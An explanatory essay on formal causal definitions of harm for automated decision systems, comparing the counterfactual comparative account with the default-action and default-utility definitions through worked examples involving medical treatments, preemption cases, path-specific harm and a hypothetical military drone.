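# Formal causal definitions of harm for AI systems and their counterexamples

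## What harm is compared with, and how causal models state it

To harm someone is, roughly, to make her worse off than some baseline. The baseline might be her condition an hour ago, the condition she would have been in if nobody had interfered, or the condition she had a right to expect. Different baselines can give different answers about whether she was harmed in a single case. In 2022, two groups of researchers published definitions of harm that specify the baseline precisely enough for a computer to apply them. Both groups had automated decisions in mind and used causal models, which describe a situation with variables and equations that link them.

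People mostly manage without a formal definition of harm. A nurse, for example, recognises harm in most cases and argues with her colleagues about the rest. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, want a formal definition because a program has no informal understanding to rely on. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the objectives that programmers give to learning algorithms, such as survival time, reoffending rates or cost. All of these score an outcome by what happened, regardless of why.

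Even people who agree on the facts can disagree about the baseline. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses an AI system to read brain scans. The system is more accurate overall than human readers, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and he dies. The family compares his death with the surgery a human reader would probably have recommended. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with what could have happened under that policy. Anyone who programs a system to avoid harm has to settle such disputes in advance.

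Beckers and colleagues also had legislation in mind. The proposal for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI systems, contained over 25 references to "harm" or "harmful", and the European Commission acknowledged that stakeholders wanted the word defined. The adopted Act (Regulation 2024/1689) does not define it, and it is not among the 68 entries on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Yet the Act defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a "serious incident" can be serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment. Recital 5, in the copy at ai-act-law.eu, lists physical, psychological, societal and economic harm but gives no test for whether an event is a harm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, changed Article 3 only by rewriting the definition of a safety component and adding two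 definitions of company size. The Act's concept of risk therefore still depends on the severity of harm, but Article 3 gives no baseline for measuring it.

### The counterfactual comparative account and its rivals

The leading philosophical answer is the counterfactual comparative account: an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, defends it against five objections. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, list among its supporters Derek Parfit and, in his earlier work, Ben Bradley, who later turned against it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives a more exact version in terms of possible worlds. An event is harmful overall for a person if she is better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur than she is as a result of it, where "closest"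 means most similar to the actual world. The word "overall" limits the account to harm on balance. A painful operation that adds years of good health harms the patient in one respect but benefits her overall.

The account has several advantages. It counts painless killing as a harm because the victim would normally have gone on to enjoy more life, even though she never experiences anything bad. It also covers harm by prevention. Hanna describes a thief who steals medicine on its way to a patient who will die without it. On this account the thief harms the patient, although he never touches her. The account does not depend on a judgment about wrongdoing, so a falling boulder can harm someone just as a push can. It also does not presuppose any particular theory of well-being. Finally, it makes harm a matter of degree, measured by the difference between the two levels of well-being. This is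 the main attraction for anyone who wants to compute harm, because they only need to estimate the two levels and subtract.

Comparing a person's well-being before and after an event is a worse test for harm than comparing it with what it would have been otherwise. Johansson and Risberg describe a boy who is recovering from a long illness when his mother, who does not want him to recover fully, gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. His well-being is the same after the drug as before, so the before-and-after comparison shows no harm, but he is worse off than he would have been without the drug.

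The main rivals are causal accounts, on which an event harms a person if it causes her to be in a bad state. Johansson and Risberg attribute such accounts to many philosophers, including Harman, Shiffrin and Thomson. These philosophers disagree about what makes a state bad. If the state must be bad in itself, painless killing is not a harm, because being dead is arguably not bad in itself. If it must be worse than the person's earlier state, the boy's mother did not harm him. On the most promising version, a state is bad if the person would have been better off not being in it. In Bontly's contrastive form of this idea, harm occurs when one event rather than another causes a person to be in one state rather than a better one. Beckers and colleagues built their definition on Bontly's.

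Johansson and Risberg, who surveyed the causal accounts with Erik Carlson, reject them all. In one of their cases, a hundred people queue to cure a sick man. Each of the first ninety-nine has a pill that would raise him to a moderately high level of well-being. The last has a strawberry-flavored pill that would raise him slightly higher. The first person in the queue gives him her pill, which seems to benefit him. But she causes him to be at a moderately high level, and in the nearest alternative where he is not at exactly that level, he gets the strawberry pill and is slightly better off. The version of the causal account that looked most promising therefore implies that she harms him by curing him.

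Matthew Hanser holds that to suffer a harm is to undergo a certain kind of event, such as the loss of a basic capacity, rather than to be in a certain state. According to Hanna, Hanser also objects that a theory of harm should sort harms into types of different moral weight, not just identify them. Hanna replies that this may be a job for theories of rights, desert and well-being, which the counterfactual account does not try to provide.

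Johansson and Risberg propose that an event harms a person if it adversely affects her well-being, without analysing "adversely affects" further. They may well be right that this fits intuition better than its competitors, but a programmer cannot use it, because the unanalysed phrase is the part she would have to write as code. Risberg, Carlson and Johansson (2024) continue the search for a more informative account in *Pitcovski's explanation-based account of harm*, where they improve a recent account by Eli Pitcovski and then argue that even the improved version faces a dilemma.

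### Bradley's case against the notion of harm

In 2012 Bradley concluded that moral theorists should stop using the notion of harm. He began with requirements that any theory of harm should meet, of which Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, counts seven. Among them, a theory should fit the data, which means in part that it must not imply that killing is normally harmless, and it should identify a common core that all harms share. Bradley found the counterfactual comparative account the most plausible candidate, according to de Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, but thought it fatally flawed. He considered preemption, in which a second cause would have brought about the same result anyway, and omission, in which someone merely fails to provide a benefit, "very serious" problems for the account. No alternative had won acceptance either. Bradley called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble",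 said that it deserved to "go the way of phlogiston" (the substance that chemists once thought burning things released), and recommended replacing it with better-behaved notions.

The counterexamples are serious, but the failure of theories of harm is weak evidence that the notion itself is defective. Johansson and Risberg take Bradley to mean that harm is a disjunction of unrelated things. If it were, a theorist could repair her account by adding disjuncts. But Bradley also objects that the counterfactual account implies harm in cases where there is none, and adding disjuncts would only produce more such cases. Bradley also suspects that people are quicker to call an act harmful when they think it wrong. If so, a theorist can discount some of the intuitions that count against her account, which is how Hanna defends the counterfactual account.

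A system designer cannot simply drop the word "harm", as Bradley advises, when a legal duty depends on it. She can stipulate a precise quantity and test it on the hard cases. A definition in a causal model is arguably the kind of better-behaved replacement Bradley wanted, whether or not it captures everything people mean by harm.

### A causal model with three variables

Suppose that a program controls the heating in a house. One winter night it switches the heating off to save energy, and the resident falls ill. A structural causal model of that night needs only three variables. *A* is 1 if the heating is off and 0 if it is on; *T* is 1 if the house gets cold and 0 if it stays warm; *Y* is 1 if the resident falls ill and 0 if she stays well. Each variable has an equation, which fixes its value from its direct causes and from background factors that the model does not explain:

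- *A* = *S*, where *S* is 1 if the program's schedule calls for switching off.
- *T* = *A*, so the house gets cold exactly when the heating is off.
- *Y* = 1 if the resident is frail and *T* = 1, or if she has caught a virus; otherwise *Y* = 0.

The heating affects the temperature and the temperature affects the resident's health, with no effects in the other direction. Like most writers in the field, Beckers and colleagues allow only models without causal loops, because the background factors then determine exactly one value for every other variable. These values can be worked out in order, starting with the variables that depend only on background factors. A context is one setting of the background factors. Here, it consists of the schedule, whether the resident is frail and whether she has the virus.

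An intervention replaces an equation with a constant. To intervene on the heating, delete *A* = *S*, write *A* = 0 in its place, and leave the other two equations as they are. This gives the recipe for a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose that on the actual night the schedule called for switching off and the resident was frail and free of the virus. Hold that context fixed. Change the action by setting *A* to 0. Then recompute: the house stays warm, so *T* = 0, and the resident stays well, so *Y* = 0. In the standard notation,

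(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*A* ← 0](*Y* = 0),

which reads: in model *M* and context *u*, had *A* been 0, *Y* would have been 0.

Switching the heating off was therefore a but-for cause of the illness, meaning that the illness would not have happened otherwise. In other contexts, the same action and illness can both occur without the action being a but-for cause. The table lists the four contexts in which the schedule calls for switching the heating off, assuming that one resident in ten is frail and that one in twenty, independently, has the virus.

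| Frail | Virus | Probability | Heating off (actual) | Heating on (counterfactual) | But-for cause of illness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 85.5% | well | well | no illness |
| yes | no | 9.5% | ill | well | yes |
| no | yes | 4.5% | ill | ill | no |
| yes | yes | 0.5% | ill | ill | no |

An investigator who knows only that the heating was off and that the resident fell ill cannot tell which of the last three rows describes the night, but she can calculate the probability that the heating made the difference. With the heating off, the total probability of illness is 14.5%, and 9.5 points of that come from the one row in which a warm house would have prevented it. The probability that the heating made the difference is therefore 9.5 divided by 14.5, or about 66%. Richens and colleagues call this the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the outcome would have been absent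 without the action, given that both occurred. They include a probability distribution over the background factors in the model, so such probabilities can always be calculated once the equations are known.

The row in which the resident is both frail and infected shows a gap in the but-for test. Either cold or the virus alone would have made her ill, so neither is a but-for cause. The test has the same gap in preemption cases.

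Reading "had it not occurred" as an intervention, which ordinary language does not require, also removes a counterexample to the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Johansson and Risberg describe a man, Robin, who is in intense pain, and an all-knowing being who therefore believes that he is. If the being had lacked that belief, it would have been because Robin was not in pain. Robin would then have been better off, so the account absurdly implies that the belief harms him. In a causal model, the pain is a cause of the belief. An intervention that removes the belief cuts its link to the pain but leaves Robin in pain, so he is no better off and the account no longer counts the belief as a harm.

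### The account in formal notation

To state the account formally, Beckers and colleagues add a variable *O* for the outcome and a utility function *U*, which assigns each outcome a number from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. *O* includes everything that matters to the person, and the modeller may intervene only on *O* as a whole. The numbers usually represent the person's own preferences, but they don't have to. Beckers and colleagues suggest that a parent's utilities might be the right ones for deciding whether going without ice cream harms a child.

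In their translation of the counterfactual comparative account, the action *X* = *x* counterfactually harms a person in context *u* of model *M* if there are outcomes *o* and *o′* and an alternative action *x′* such that:

- C1: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ *X* = *x* and *O* = *o*. The action and the outcome *o* both actually occur.
- C2: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x′*](*O* = *o′*). Had the agent done *x′* instead, the outcome would have been *o′*.
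- C3: *U*(*o*) < *U*(*o′*). The actual outcome is worse for the person.

C3 can hold only if *o* and *o′* differ, so the three conditions together require that the action be a but-for cause of the outcome and that the outcome be worse than the one it replaced. In the heating example, the outcome is the resident's health, with utility 1 if she stays well and 0.4 if she falls ill. If she is frail and has no virus, switching the heating off harms her, lowering the utility by 0.6. If she has the virus, the outcome is the same either way, so switching it off does not harm her.

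Hanna's formulation compares the actual outcome with the closest world where the event does not occur, whereas in the translation, C2 allows any alternative that the modeller has included among the values of *X*. This difference matters for machines. The two versions agree when there are two possible actions, but they can disagree when there are more. Johansson and Risberg retell a case of Carlson's that shows this. Batman can press one of four buttons. The first would leave him very well off, the second slightly less so, the third very badly off, and the fourth worse still. If he had not pressed the second, he would have pressed the first; if he had not pressed the third, he would have pressed the fourth. On the closest-world version, pressing the second button therefore harms him and pressing the third does not. Someone who wanted to avoid harm would then have a reason to prefer the third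 button to the second, although it would leave him far worse off.

The formal version removes this anomaly by counting a press of the third button as harm, since two better buttons were available. But pressing the second button still counts as harm, as does every action for which the model contains a better alternative. An assistant that helped its user a great deal would therefore have harmed her if it could have helped slightly more. The modeller can also change the verdict by adding or deleting an alternative.

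Both definitions of 2022 therefore add a default to the comparison. In the default-action definition, Richens and colleagues choose one alternative, the default action, and measure harm by how much better off the person would have been under it. Under the default-utility definition of Beckers and colleagues, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome below a chosen level of well-being, the default utility. They use a test of actual causation that is wider than the but-for test.

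## Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues introduce their definition with an imagined disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Doctors can choose between two treatments. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%. Both treatments therefore have a survival rate of 80%.

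Doctors, according to Richens and colleagues, systematically favour treatment 1, although survival rates alone give no reason to choose it over treatment 2. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered on their own, and treatment 1 does not. Richens and colleagues cite no survey showing that doctors have this preference, but the claim is plausible. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, dispute much of the analysis that follows, but they accept that doctors have this preference and that treatment 1 is less harmful.

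### Eight kinds of patient

The percentages describe groups of patients. They leave open whether a particular woman who died after treatment 2 would have lived without it, and a measure of harm has to answer that question. The causal model of Richens and colleagues answers it with three background factors, which might be genetic. Each patient either has or lacks each factor, and the three are statistically independent:

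- Robustness, which half of all patients have. A robust patient recovers from the disease without treatment.
- Resistance to treatment 1, which 40% have. Treatment 1 does nothing for a resistant patient.
- Allergy to treatment 2, which 20% have. Treatment 2 kills an allergic patient.

Let *A* be the doctor's action, with the values 0 for no treatment, 1 for treatment 1 and 2 for treatment 2. Let *Y* be 1 if the patient survives and 0 if she dies. The equation for *Y* has one clause for each action:

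- If *A* = 0, then *Y* = 1 exactly when the patient is robust.
- If *A* = 1, then *Y* = 1 exactly when she is robust or not resistant.
- If *A* = 2, then *Y* = 1 exactly when she is not allergic.

Three yes/no factors make eight contexts, or eight kinds of patient. Multiplying the probabilities of the factors gives the share of each kind.

| Robust | Resistant to 1 | Allergic to 2 | Share | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
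|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 24% | lives | lives | lives |
| yes | no | yes | 6% | lives | lives | dies |
| yes | yes | no | 16% | lives | lives | lives |
| yes | yes | yes | 4% | lives | lives | dies |
| no | no | no | 24% | dies | lives | lives |
| no | no | yes | 6% | dies | lives | dies |
| no | yes | no | 16% | dies | dies | lives |
| no | yes | yes | 4% | dies | dies | dies |

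In the table, the shares of patients who live add up to 50% without treatment and 80% with either drug, as the story requires. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would also have died untreated, but treatment 2 kills the robust patients who are allergic to it. They make up 10% of all patients (6% plus 4%).

That 10% depends on robustness and allergy being independent, which is not part of the story. If only patients who are not robust could have the allergy, treatment 2 would still cure 80% and kill 20%, but everyone it killed would have died of the disease anyway. The zero for treatment 1 is more secure because it follows from the stipulation that the drug either cures a patient or does nothing.

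### The definition of harm and benefit

Suppose a patient received treatment 2 and died, and her doctor wants to know how much the treatment harmed her. The doctor first uses her treatment and death to narrow down the background factors. Only allergic patients die after treatment 2, so she belongs to one of the four allergic rows. He then recomputes the outcome with the action set to the default, here no treatment, as in the heating example. Half of all allergic patients are robust, so the probability that she would have lived without treatment is one half. If survival has utility 1 and death 0, the harm to her is 0.5.

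The general formula of Richens and colleagues needs a few symbols. The agent took action *a*, the outcome was *y*, and the default action is *ā*. A further symbol, *z*, stands for any known facts that the action cannot change, such as the patient's medical history. *Y*(*ā*) is the outcome that would have followed from the default action, and *U* is the person's utility function. The harm is

*h*(*a*, *z*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*(*ā*) = *y′* | *a*, *z*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *z*, *y′*) − *U*(*a*, *z*, *y*)},

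where the sum runs over every outcome *y′* that the default might have produced. The benefit has the two utilities the other way round:

*b*(*a*, *z*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*(*ā*) = *y′* | *a*, *z*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*a*, *z*, *y*) − *U*(*ā*, *z*, *y′*)}.

The harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default action, weighted by the probability of that given what happened. The benefit is the amount by which she would have been worse off, weighted the same way.

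Both formulas apply once the outcome is known. A doctor who is still deciding needs the expected harm and the expected benefit, which are the averages of *h* and *b* over the action's possible outcomes. With treatment 2, 20% of patients die, each with a harm of 0.5, and the survivors suffer no harm, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Half of the 80% who survive would have died untreated, so the expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With treatment 1, everyone who dies would have died anyway, so the expected harm is 0. Treatment 1 "cures" 60% of patients, but half of those would have recovered without it. The survivors are therefore the 50% of patients who are robust and another 30% whom the drug saves, so the expected benefit is 0.3.

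The maximum with zero keeps harms and benefits from cancelling out. Without it, harm would be the default utility minus the actual utility, even when the result was negative. Averaged over all patients, this would be 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 for both drugs, so the formula would no longer distinguish them. Cancelling can also hide harm to a single person. Suppose an operation leaves a man with a disability, at utility 0.5, and that without it he would have been equally likely to recover fully or die. On average, the operation makes him no better or worse off. With the maximum, it has a harm of 0.25 and a benefit of 0.25, which reflect the chance that he would otherwise have recovered fully and the chance that he would otherwise have died.

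*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) later used the same form to define the harm that an AI system itself expects its decisions to cause. The definition compares a decision with a default decision, and harm again has a minimum of zero.

### The decomposition of expected utility

Richens and colleagues prove that harm and benefit, defined in this way, together account for the whole difference in expected utility between an action and the default:

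E[*U* | *a*, *z*] − E[*U* | *ā*, *z*] = E[*b* | *a*, *z*] − E[*h* | *a*, *z*].

The proof uses the identity max{0, *D*} − max{0, −*D*} = *D*, which holds for any number *D*. If *D* is zero or positive, the first maximum is *D* and the second is 0. If *D* is negative, the first is 0 and the second is −*D*, so the difference is 0 − (−*D*) = *D*.

Now let *D* be *U*(*a*, *z*, *y*) − *U*(*ā*, *z*, *y′*), the actual utility minus the utility under the default. The formula for benefit contains max{0, *D*} and the formula for harm contains max{0, −*D*}. Subtracting expected harm from expected benefit therefore removes both maxima and leaves the average of *D*:

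E[*b* | *a*, *z*] − E[*h* | *a*, *z*] = Σ P(*Y*(*a*) = *y*, *Y*(*ā*) = *y′* | *z*) × [*U*(*a*, *z*, *y*) − *U*(*ā*, *z*, *y′*)],

where the sum runs over every pair of outcomes *y* and *y′*. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages. The first utility in the brackets does not depend on *y′*, so its average needs only the probabilities of the outcomes under *a*, and it equals E[*U* | *a*, *z*]. The second does not depend on *y*, so its average needs only the probabilities of the outcomes under *ā*, and it equals E[*U* | *ā*, *z*]. This completes the proof.

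The argument assumes that no unobserved factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. If doctors could recognise robust patients and tended to leave them untreated, more than 50% of the untreated would survive, and this rate would overstate how often patients in general would survive without treatment.

The example bears the theorem out:

| Action | Expected utility | Gain over no treatment | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
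|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

When the only outcomes are recovery and death, as here, the theorem reduces to a simpler identity. The difference a treatment makes to the recovery rate equals the probability that it benefits a patient minus the probability that it harms her. Beckers and colleagues point out that this identity already appears in a dispute among statisticians about harm in precision medicine, and that the theorem extends it to any number of treatments and outcomes.

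### Why expected utility cannot separate the treatments

The theorem explains why a program that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between the two drugs. An action's expected utility equals the default action's expected utility, plus the expected benefit, minus the expected harm, so adding the same amount to the benefit and the harm leaves the total unchanged. Treatment 2 has 0.1 more of each than treatment 1. On average, of every 1,000 patients, it saves 100 more of those who would have died untreated and kills 100 who would have recovered, and the program gives these two changes equal weight.

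If 19% of patients were allergic to treatment 2 instead of 20%, its survival rate would be 81%, and the program would go from being indifferent to always choosing the more harmful drug. Of every 1,000 patients, ten more would survive than with treatment 1, but treatment 2 would kill 95 who would have recovered untreated.

More survival data would not help the program. The survival rates are the totals of the table's last three columns, but harm depends on how often the same patient would live under one option and die under another, which only the rows show. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) states that if a loss function scores only the outcome that occurs, the expected loss depends only on how often each outcome occurs under the chosen decision. If the function also scores the outcomes that would have occurred under other decisions, the expected loss depends on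 the joint distribution of the outcomes under all the decisions. A trial that gives each patient one treatment does not reveal that joint distribution, so survival rates alone could not confirm the figure of 0.1.

Richens and colleagues break the tie by subtracting expected harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from expected utility. Any positive weight makes treatment 1 the better choice.

Whether the tie needs breaking is less clear. A patient who cares only about surviving has an 80% chance with either drug, and in the example neither she nor her doctor can tell in advance whether she is allergic. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) prefer an "interventionist" definition, on which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard care. If the standard is no treatment, neither drug is harmful on this definition, and it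 gives no reason to choose one over the other. Richens and colleagues reply, in effect, that the disease kills the patients who die after treatment 1, while the doctor's drug kills those who die after treatment 2. That seems a good reason for a doctor, who has to answer for the deaths she causes, to prefer treatment 1. It gives the patient much less reason, unless she too minds how she dies. The example shows that the counterfactual definition picks up a difference that survival rates miss, but not how much that difference should matter in a decision.

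### What the user has to supply

To calculate harm under this definition, a user has to supply a causal model, a utility function and a default action. The user can also choose to count only the effects that follow certain causal paths, for example by excluding those that run through other people's reactions. Richens and colleagues compare this with measuring the effect of a treatment, where the researcher has to choose a baseline treatment and can also restrict the measurement to certain paths.

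The definition does not help her find any of these inputs. Richens and colleagues derive their results assuming that the causal model is known, which they concede is unlikely in complex domains. Their formula allows utilities to depend on the action as well as the outcome, so a patient who dreads one of the drugs can assign a lower utility to surviving with it.

They offer no general method for choosing the default action either. In their view, people who talk about harm usually have a comparison in mind already, such as a placebo when they discuss the harms of a medicine, or standard clinical practice when they accuse a doctor of negligence. Without a comparison, the question of whether an action was harmful is ambiguous, much like the question of whether a treatment was effective. The default can also be a policy that prescribes different actions for different patients or chooses between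 actions at random.

Fixing a single default avoids one fault of the formal version of the counterfactual comparative account, which counts an action as harmful if a better alternative was available. For example, a patient who is resistant but neither robust nor allergic dies after treatment 1, but treatment 2 would have saved her. The formal version therefore implies that treatment 1 harmed her, whereas on the default-action definition it did not, because she would also have died with no treatment.

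The choice of default can also reverse a verdict. With treatment 1 as the default, a doctor who gives no treatment harms the 30% of patients whom treatment 1 would have saved. With no treatment as the default, the same doctor causes no harm, even though half of her patients die. Beckers and colleagues find this unacceptable, because anyone who aims only to avoid harm would then prefer doing nothing to giving treatment 2. Richens and colleagues answer that the default scores zero harm only because an action is never worse than itself, so the score doesn't show that the default is harmless.

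The figure for treatment 2 is open to dispute even when the default is no treatment. The drug kills 20% of patients, but the definition counts only half of them as harmed, because the disease would have killed the other half anyway. In that other half, the allergic reaction preempts the disease as the cause of death. Beckers and colleagues, who use a wider test of causation and compare each option with all the others, put the harm at 20% of patients for treatment 2 and 16% for treatment 1.

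## A heart attack, a robbery and a second cause in waiting

Treatment 2 kills some patients who would otherwise have died of the disease. Many philosophers consider such cases of preemption the most serious problem for the counterfactual comparative account of harm, and both groups of researchers needed an answer to them.

Beckers and colleagues use an example from Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. The heart attack seems to have harmed him about as badly as anything could. But without it he would have lived only a millisecond longer and been no better off otherwise, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

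The formal version gives the same result. Let *H* be 1 if Batman has a heart attack, *C* be 1 if the cannonball hits him and *D* be 1 if he dies. In the actual context all three are 1. Setting *H* to 0 leaves *D* at 1, so the alternative outcome is no better than the actual one and condition C3 fails. Setting *C* to 0 also leaves *D* at 1, because the heart attack has already killed him. On this account, neither event harms Batman, even though he dies. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman quotes Neil Feit, who calls such results "disastrous".

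Philosophers of causation already knew about this problem. David Lewis used preemption to argue that an event can cause an outcome that would have occurred without it, and Beckers and colleagues describe this conclusion as universally accepted. They think the account of harm fails for the same reason as the but-for test of causation, and that a better test of causation should fix both.

### A test that holds some facts fixed

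Beckers and colleagues adopt a definition of actual causation that Halpern, one of the three, published in 2015. It keeps the but-for test but lets the investigator hold other variables at their actual values while she changes the suspected cause. They state it in a contrastive form, because harm involves a comparison between two outcomes. In context *u* of model *M*, the event *X* = *x*, as opposed to *X* = *x′*, causes the outcome *o*, as opposed to *o′*, if three conditions hold:

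- AC1: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ *X* = *x* and *O* = *o*. The cause and the outcome both actually occur.
- AC2: There is a set of variables *W*, with actual values *w*, such that (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*](*O* = *o′*), where *o′* differs from *o*. With *W* held at its actual values, the alternative *x′* would have led to *o′*.
- AC3: *X* is minimal. No smaller part of *X* satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 matters only when *X* stands for several variables together. It prevents Batman's heart attack and the colour of his cape from counting together as a cause of his death. AC2 is the main condition. If *W* is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. Otherwise, the investigator asks what difference the cause would have made with the variables in *W* held at their actual values. So she cannot show that the heart attack killed Batman by supposing that the cannonball missed, because it hit him.

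### The default-utility definition in full

The definition also needs a utility function *U* and a default utility *d*, both on the scale from 0 to 1. An action or event *X* = *x* with the actual outcome *o* harms a person if, for some alternative *x′*:

- H1: *U*(*o*) < *d*. The outcome is worse for her than the default.
- H2: For some outcome *o′* with *U*(*o′*) > *U*(*o*), the event *X* = *x*, as opposed to *X* = *x′*, causes *o*, as opposed to *o′*. The event causes the actual outcome rather than a better one.

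It strictly harms her if a further condition holds for the same alternative:

- H3: *U*(*o*) ≤ *U*(*o″*), where *o″* is the outcome that *x′* would have led to with nothing held fixed.

H1 is meant to separate harms from failures to benefit, such as keeping golf clubs that one might have given away. H3 separates out cases in which the alternative would have left the person worse off, such as when a car hits a fence to avoid a deadlier crash.

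Beckers and colleagues reject a simpler definition, which counts as harm anything that causes an outcome worse than the default, because the default may be unattainable. Some operations can give a patient only temporary relief. If the default is normal health, the simpler definition implies that such an operation harms her even when it succeeds.

It also gives the wrong answer when the default is achievable. In a case that Beckers and colleagues take from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, Barney has a painful disease. Pill A alone would cure him partly, pills A and B together would cure him completely, and nothing helps without pill A. Barney confuses the effect of taking pill A alone with the effect of taking both, so he takes only pill A. The default is a full cure, so taking pill A causes an outcome worse than the default. But without pill A, he would not have been cured at all. H2 compares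 his partial cure with that worse outcome, so pill A does not harm him.

To apply the definition to Batman, Beckers and colleagues add two variables that record how he dies. *S* is 1 if his heart stops because of the heart attack, and *K* is 1 if the cannonball kills him. The equations are:

- *S* = *H*.
- *K* = not-*S* and *C*. The cannonball kills Batman only if it hits him while his heart is still beating.
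- *D* = *S* or *K*. Batman dies if either of them kills him.

| Change to the model | *S* | *K* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what actually happened) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No heart attack | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No heart attack, *K* held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we remove only the heart attack, Batman still dies, so the heart attack fails the but-for test. But *K* is actually 0, because Batman was already dead when the cannonball struck him. Under AC2, we can hold *K* at 0 while removing the heart attack, and then Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death. Suppose life has utility 1, death has utility 0 and the default is 1. His death is below the default, so H1 holds, and it is worse than the life he has when *K* stays at 0, so H2 holds too. The heart attack therefore harmed him. The cannonball did not harm him, because without it he dies whichever other variables we hold at their actual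 values.

The harm is also strict. H3 requires only that the actual outcome, Batman's death, be no better than the alternative, his death by cannonball, and both have utility 0.

Richens and colleagues overlook such cases when they comment on the definition. They write that H3 implies H2, and that strict harm is therefore essentially their own measure, maximized over all possible defaults and cut off at the default utility. But Batman dies with or without the heart attack, so their measure, with no paths blocked, is 0 under every default, even though he suffers strict harm.

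Two different outcomes can also be equally bad. Beckers and colleagues imagine someone, say a mother, who must choose which of two children will live. She chooses the first and the second dies, but the reverse would have been just as bad for her. If the investigator holds fixed that the first child lives and switches the choice to the second, both children live. The choice therefore strictly harms the mother, although no option open to her would have saved both. This analysis also seems to conflict with Beckers and colleagues' rule that the modeller may intervene only on the outcome as a whole, since the first child's survival seems to be part of the outcome.

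### Alice, Eve and the blocked path

Richens and colleagues use a different method. In their example, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and if she had not, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Let *A* be 1 if Alice robs Bob, *E* be 1 if Eve does and *B* be 1 if Bob still has his clubs. Eve robs Bob exactly when Alice does not, so *E* = 1 − *A*. Bob keeps his clubs only if *A* and *E* are both 0. His utility equals *B*, and Alice's default action is not to rob him.

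Without Alice's robbery, Eve takes the clubs, so Bob's utility is 0 under the default as well. The total harm, which counts every causal path from Alice's action, is max{0, 0 − 0} = 0.

Richens and colleagues hold that people who call Alice's robbery harmful mean its effect on Bob apart from its effect on Eve. They measure this with path-specific harm, which takes five steps:

1. List the causal arrows. Here they run from *A* to *E*, from *A* to *B* and from *E* to *B*. Choose which to block, in this case the arrow from *A* to *E*.
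2. Use the known facts to update the probabilities of the background factors, as in the ordinary definition. In this example nothing is uncertain.
3. Set the action to its default, *A* = 0. Wherever an arrow is blocked, keep using the actual value of the cause. Eve's equation therefore still contains *A* = 1, which gives *E* = 0.
4. Work out the remaining variables. The equation for Bob's clubs contains the new value *A* = 0 and also *E* = 0, so *B* = 1.
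5. Put the two utilities into the formula for harm. The result is max{0, 1 − 0} = 1.

This is the direct harm. To calculate it, we suppose that Alice leaves Bob's clubs alone but Eve still acts as if Alice had robbed him. Richens and colleagues describe a badly designed medical trial that calls for the same method, because the patients who receive no treatment get extra care instead. To find out how well the treatment itself works, a researcher has to exclude the effect of the extra care.

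Harms along separate paths do not add up to the total. Blocking the arrow from *A* to *B* instead leaves only the path through Eve. The equation for Bob's clubs then still contains *A* = 1, so he has lost them whatever Eve does, and the harm along this path is 0. The direct harm is 1, and the indirect and total harms are both 0.

The theorem about expected utility, which equates benefit minus harm with the gain in utility over the default, also fails. Bob's gain is 0, since he loses the clubs either way, but his direct benefit minus his direct harm is −1. Richens and colleagues object to Halpern's definition partly because the theorem would not hold under it, but it does not hold under their own definition of direct harm either.

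In the robbery, blocking the arrow from Alice to Eve has the same effect as holding *E* at 0 under AC2. Beckers and colleagues accept that with suitable paths the two methods agree on both the robbery and Batman's death, but doubt that they always will. For Batman, the arrow to block is the one from *S* to *K*, but the reason for blocking it has to be different. Richens and colleagues exclude Eve because her reaction is a separate person's act, whereas nobody reacts to Batman's heart attack. A rule that excluded only other people's reactions would therefore still give a total harm of 0. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of paths to the user, which causes trouble when the action prevents something worse.

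### The drone and the refugee camp

Beckers and colleagues also give a military example, in which a drone must decide whether to bomb a suspected enemy camp. Two camps lie close together, and the drone cannot tell which one houses civilian refugees and which one houses rebels who are about to attack and kill all the refugees. The drone considers only the refugees' expected utility, so it bombs the suspected camp. If the rebels are inside, the refugees survive, and if the refugees are inside, they would have died anyway. The camp turns out to house the refugees.

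The bomb corresponds to the heart attack, and the rebels' attack corresponds to the cannonball. The total harm to each refugee is 0, because holding fire would not have saved her. But the rebels did not kill her, and with that fact held fixed, she would have lived if the drone had not bombed the camp. The drone therefore strictly harmed her, and the direct harm is 1.

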